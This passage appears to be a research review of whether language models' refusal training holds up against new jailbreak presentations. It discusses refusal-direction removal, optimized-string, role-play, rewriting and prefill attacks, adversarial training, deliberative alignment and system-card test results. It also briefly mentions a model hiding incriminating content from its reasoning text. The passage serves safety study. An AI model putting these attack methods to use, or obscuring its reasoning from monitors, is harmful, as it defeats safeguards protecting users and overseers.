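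This study offers some of the best evidence that training can protect against presentations it didn't include. The harmful training prompts covered many topics, and the method doesn't rely on practising particular attacks. However, Coalson and Hong used five of the six kinds of attack to choose which round's model to keep, so the results for those five are not fully independent. The sixth kind, optimized strings, played no part in that choice. Its success rate fell from 17.5–59.5% in the original models to 1.0–3.0% in the trained ones, even though the attack optimized new strings against each trained model.

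Two other attacks also adjusted their prompts to each trained model. One evolves role-play templates, and the other has a language model rewrite the request after each failure. The rewriting attack succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any trained model. These are strong standard attacks, but none targets the way these models refuse. The tests also left out translation and many-shot prompts.

The highest remaining success rate among the six attacks was 21.5%, down from 82.0%, for an attack on Gemma 2 9B that reverses the order of the words. When Coalson and Hong gave the same model a simpler kind of refusal training, the attack's success rate stayed at 82.0%. In that model, the attack weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model answered cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. In this case, at least,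 the attack worked by suppressing the refusal direction.

### Are the new mechanisms really redundant?

To check for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed all ten training directions at once from their main version of Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful requests it answered rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with just one direction removed per round, the share rose to 97%. However, the main version had been trained to refuse with many of these directions missing, so the test closely resembles its training.

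A more demanding test is to search the trained models for a new direction to remove. In Llama 3 8B, removing a direction computed from averages had no effect on refusal, but removing one found by optimization made the trained model answer 17.0% of harmful requests, compared with 93.0% for the original model. The training therefore made refusal much harder to switch off, though not impossible.

Only some of the ten directions are working mechanisms. When Coalson and Hong added each one to harmless requests in Llama 3 8B, five lowered compliance below 80% and three lowered it below 10%. On harmful requests, the first five were active and the last five were close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced a kind of refusal that a single direction can't capture. This is plausible but doesn't explain the mechanism.

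They also measured how different attacks affected the five active directions. Optimized strings weakened all five by 10% to 15%. The evolved templates and the rewritten requests, both written in natural language, had similar effects to each other, weakening the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. No attack shut down every direction, so some refusal signal always remained.

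Redundancy may account for only part of the protection. On Gemma 2 2B, the version that removed one direction at a time had an attack success rate of roughly 6% over four attacks, about five times the full method's 1.2%. The rate before training was 54.8%, so most of the reduction came from training the model to refuse with some direction removed. A rival method, which trains models to resist harmful changes to their internal states, had an average rate of 2.1%, a difference from the full method that was not statistically significant. However, its models answered only 61% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 80% for the fail-closed models.

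Attackers with more control can still succeed. When Coalson and Hong generated up to 7,200 random misspellings and other small variations of each request, at least one worked on 14.0% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 12.0% to Gemma 2 2B, down from 98.0% and 82.0%. When they wrote the first few words of the model's answer for it, which some systems allow, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, although it had the lowest attack success rate in the main tests.

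## Do larger models and reasoning models generalize better?

Most of the experiments on circuits and training used open models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. Commercial models are more capable, and many reason before answering. A more capable model should be better at recognizing a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. It should also understand more disguises, and larger models may learn faster from demonstrations, as Anil and colleagues found in the Claude 2.0 family.

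These expectations are compatible. Let c be the probability that a model understands a disguised request, and r the probability that it refuses once it has understood. It then gives a harmful answer with probability c(1 − r). Here are three invented models:

| Model | c | r | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.4 | 48% |
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% |

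The weak and strong models look about equally safe, but the weak one is safe only because it can't read the request. When Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 requests in Base64, the results resembled the first two rows. Whether the best models have reached the third row depends on what makes r grow.

### What size changes by itself

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied model size separately from safety training. They used Pythia research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most of their tests, which did not involve refusal, they fine-tuned the models to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary email, then added a short string of tokens to each text to try to change the model's decision. They counted only texts that the model had sorted correctly without the string,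 much as the generalization gap counts only requests that a model refuses in plain form.

Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

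The exception was a test of refusal, in which Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests that each model had refused in plain form. Each model resisted better than the next smaller one. They think this is because the chat versions had undergone safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. This explanation fits their other experiments, but they didn't test it by training chat models with and without safety data.

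Attacks on larger models also take more computation, partly because every attempt requires running a larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured this computation for attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Attacks on the larger models took more computation, although the number of steps was about the same at every size. The increase varied between kinds of attack, and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve to the same degree. Someone who types a role-play prompt into a chat window needs almost none of this computation.

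### Training against attacks

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which developers attack the current model, add the attacked texts to its training data with the correct labels, and repeat. Five rounds lowered attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of protection but more computation in total. The larger models kept whatever advantage they started with but did not widen it.

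The tests most relevant to generalization changed the attack after training:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized string at the end | Weaker optimized string at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random string at the end | Optimized string at the end | Small models gained more than large ones |
| Optimized string at the end | The same kind, 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
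| Optimized string at the end | The same kind, at the beginning | Protection did not carry over reliably at any size |

The third row is good evidence that scale can help a model generalize from its safety training. The fourth shows that this benefit can disappear when only the position of the string changes, though Howe and colleagues ran that test only once for each model because it was expensive. All of these strings are also much more similar to each other than a role-play is to a translation, so the table may overstate how well large models would handle a new kind of presentation.

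Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. When the compute used for adversarial training doubled on a model of fixed size, an attacker needed more compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time, but less than twice as much. If attack compute grew as the square root of training compute, for example, four times the training would only double the compute an attacker needs. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack, though this is a long extrapolation from spam filters.

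There are fewer comparisons between model sizes for ordinary presentations. When Chowdhury and colleagues presented harmful requests as part of a security exercise, Llama 3.1 70B refused far more often than the 8B version but still failed to refuse about a third of them. Meta may not have trained the two models identically, so size may not explain the whole difference.

### Reasoning about a written policy

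Scale is not the only way to raise r. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. A reasoning model first receives a prompt x together with the relevant policy s. It writes some reasoning z, which applies the policy to the prompt, and an answer y. A second model that also has the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to minimize

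−log π(z, y | x).

The model therefore has to recall the policy on its own. The next stage is reinforcement learning with a judge that has access to the policy. The first stage resembles Irpan and colleagues' output matching, except that the target response is generated from the request with the rules attached instead of from the plain request.

Reasoning could help with unfamiliar presentations because the model can work out what the user wants before deciding whether to answer. Given a scene about an intelligence officer, it might write that the user is asking for working instructions, and then apply the rule for plain requests. This can fail if the model misreads the request, or if it reads the request correctly and answers anyway, as o1 sometimes did with requests in the past tense and Qwen3 14B did in role-play. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces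 unsafe behaviour in models trained to reason about safety to their base models, which suggests that this training doesn't fully replace behaviour learned earlier.

Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models have given conflicting results. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 resisted past-tense requests much better than GPT-4o. But when Yanshu Wang and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, the model responded less safely to jailbreaks under both of their system prompts. The Qwen comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning because the weights are the same. However, it is evidence about reasoning in general, and a model better trained on what to reason about might behave differently.

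A later OpenAI test approximates the comparison between x and W(x). To test GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its models should refuse. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributes some of the Instant errors to grading mistakes. The result is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but the Thinking and Instant versions may also differ in their training.

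A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable sign of what the model recognized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If later models mention the danger in their reasoning less often before complying, they could be complying less or just writing less down.

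### The strongest models of late 2026

OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra provide some of the best evidence on how a model handles harmful requests presented in ways its training data didn't cover. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that protect the product. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity written by attacker models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

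Astra failed on 8.5% of all the prompts. If that figure comes from the same fixed set, Astra failed on at most 17% of the new attacker's prompts, because they make up half the set. Separate rates for the two halves would be more informative.

The comparison with Sol needs more caution, because the attackers wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each answer a random 10% of harmful prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first. The first model fails on all of the remaining prompts and the second fails on 10% of them, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges it expected low refusal rates from the older models for this reason.

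OpenAI also tested models against attackers that adapt over several turns. None of these attackers were used in training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that were. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help on any attempt, and Astra did better than earlier models. This test is much harder than one fixed prompt, and the result is promising evidence of generalization. However, the new attackers may still present requests in ways the model saw in training, such as role-play. OpenAI credits the gains to new robustness training, so they are not evidence that greater capability is enough to improve generalization.

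Anthropic's results support that caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests in seven languages without the production classifiers. The table gives the share of clearly harmful requests that got a harmless response, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: no system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt | Harmless requests refused: no system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
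|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in September, but without a system prompt it gave a harmful response to 5.33% of the harmful requests, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. It also did worse than Opus 5, mostly on requests about illegal drugs. It tended to decline the explicit request and then add practical details while giving harm-reduction advice. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and some discouraged drug use, so part of the increase may be defensible.

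The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses to 0.47%, about a tenth of the earlier rate. The weights and the kinds of request were the same, so the model's caution depends a great deal on the text around a request, whether it comes from an attacker or is a developer's safety instructions. Developers who leave out such instructions get the less cautious behaviour. The table combines all seven languages, so it doesn't show whether refusal weakens in any of them.

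Anthropic's policy experts also read longer conversations and found the new model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise. They had noticed a similar weakness for fiction and role-play in Opus 5, which Anthropic reports has high harmless rates on single requests. The experts did not find these failures pervasive, and the claude.ai system prompt reduced them, but much smaller models failed on the same framings.

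Long conversations seem harder for Fable 5.1 as well. On suicide and self-harm, 99.30% of its responses to single risky requests were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (± 14 points) of simulated conversations. This drop is not a generalization gap, because the conversation test also measures how well the model supports a distressed person, and one poor reply fails the whole conversation. For example, a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each reply right would pass about 60% of ten-reply conversations.

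Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but was slightly more vulnerable when someone else wrote the start of its answer or gave it a harmful system prompt.

### Separating the model from its classifiers

Commercial products surround the model with classifiers, which examine requests, answers or the model's internal activations and can block an exchange. If a model answers a share a of harmful prompts and the classifiers miss a share m of those answers, the attack success rate for the product is

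a × m.

If a model answers 10% of harmful prompts and sits behind a classifier that misses 1%, the product as a whole answers 0.1% of them. If a model answers 90% and its classifier misses 0.1%, the product answers 0.09%. The second product looks slightly safer, although its model refuses far less often.

After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic responded with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This makes users safer, but the figure doesn't show that the model itself learned to refuse anything new.

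Classifiers also block some harmless requests that the model would have answered, because Anthropic sets them to let a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when Anthropic tested the model alone, but its cybersecurity classifiers still blocked some legitimate defensive work.

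The published results for these models separate the layers to different degrees:

| Test | Production classifiers | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra | Off | The model |
| Anthropic's request tests, no system prompt | Off | The model |
| Anthropic's request tests, claude.ai | Off | The model and its system prompt |
| Outside cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1 | On | The whole product |
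| Fable 5's new classifier | On | Mainly the classifier |

In outside tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions the testers got one, but only with the help of a weaker model and from material that mostly looked harmless by itself. Fable 5.1 never saw the overall goal, so these sessions don't show that its refusals failed to generalize to a new way of presenting a harmful request. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 queries, both on topics with legitimate as well as harmful uses. These are strong results for the product, but they can't show how often the model would have refused without its classifiers.

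With the classifiers on, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's own automated attacker, which had 400 calls per task and could go back and try again. Without them, Fable 5.1 had done worse than Fable 5 on general harmful requests. The two tests cover different subjects, so the classifiers may not explain the difference, but a product's results can hold steady even if the underlying model gets worse.

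Comparing products built on the same model could help separate the effects of added safeguards from those of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Giving both the same wrapped requests in those subjects would show how much the extra safeguards add. Measuring the model by itself would require running Mythos with no classifiers.

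The boundary between a model and its safeguards is becoming less clear. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when OpenAI's systems flag a user as potentially high-risk, so the model produces these refusals in response to a signal from outside the conversation. If a tester's account were flagged halfway through a series of jailbreaks, refusals would increase even if the later prompts were no easier to recognize as harmful.
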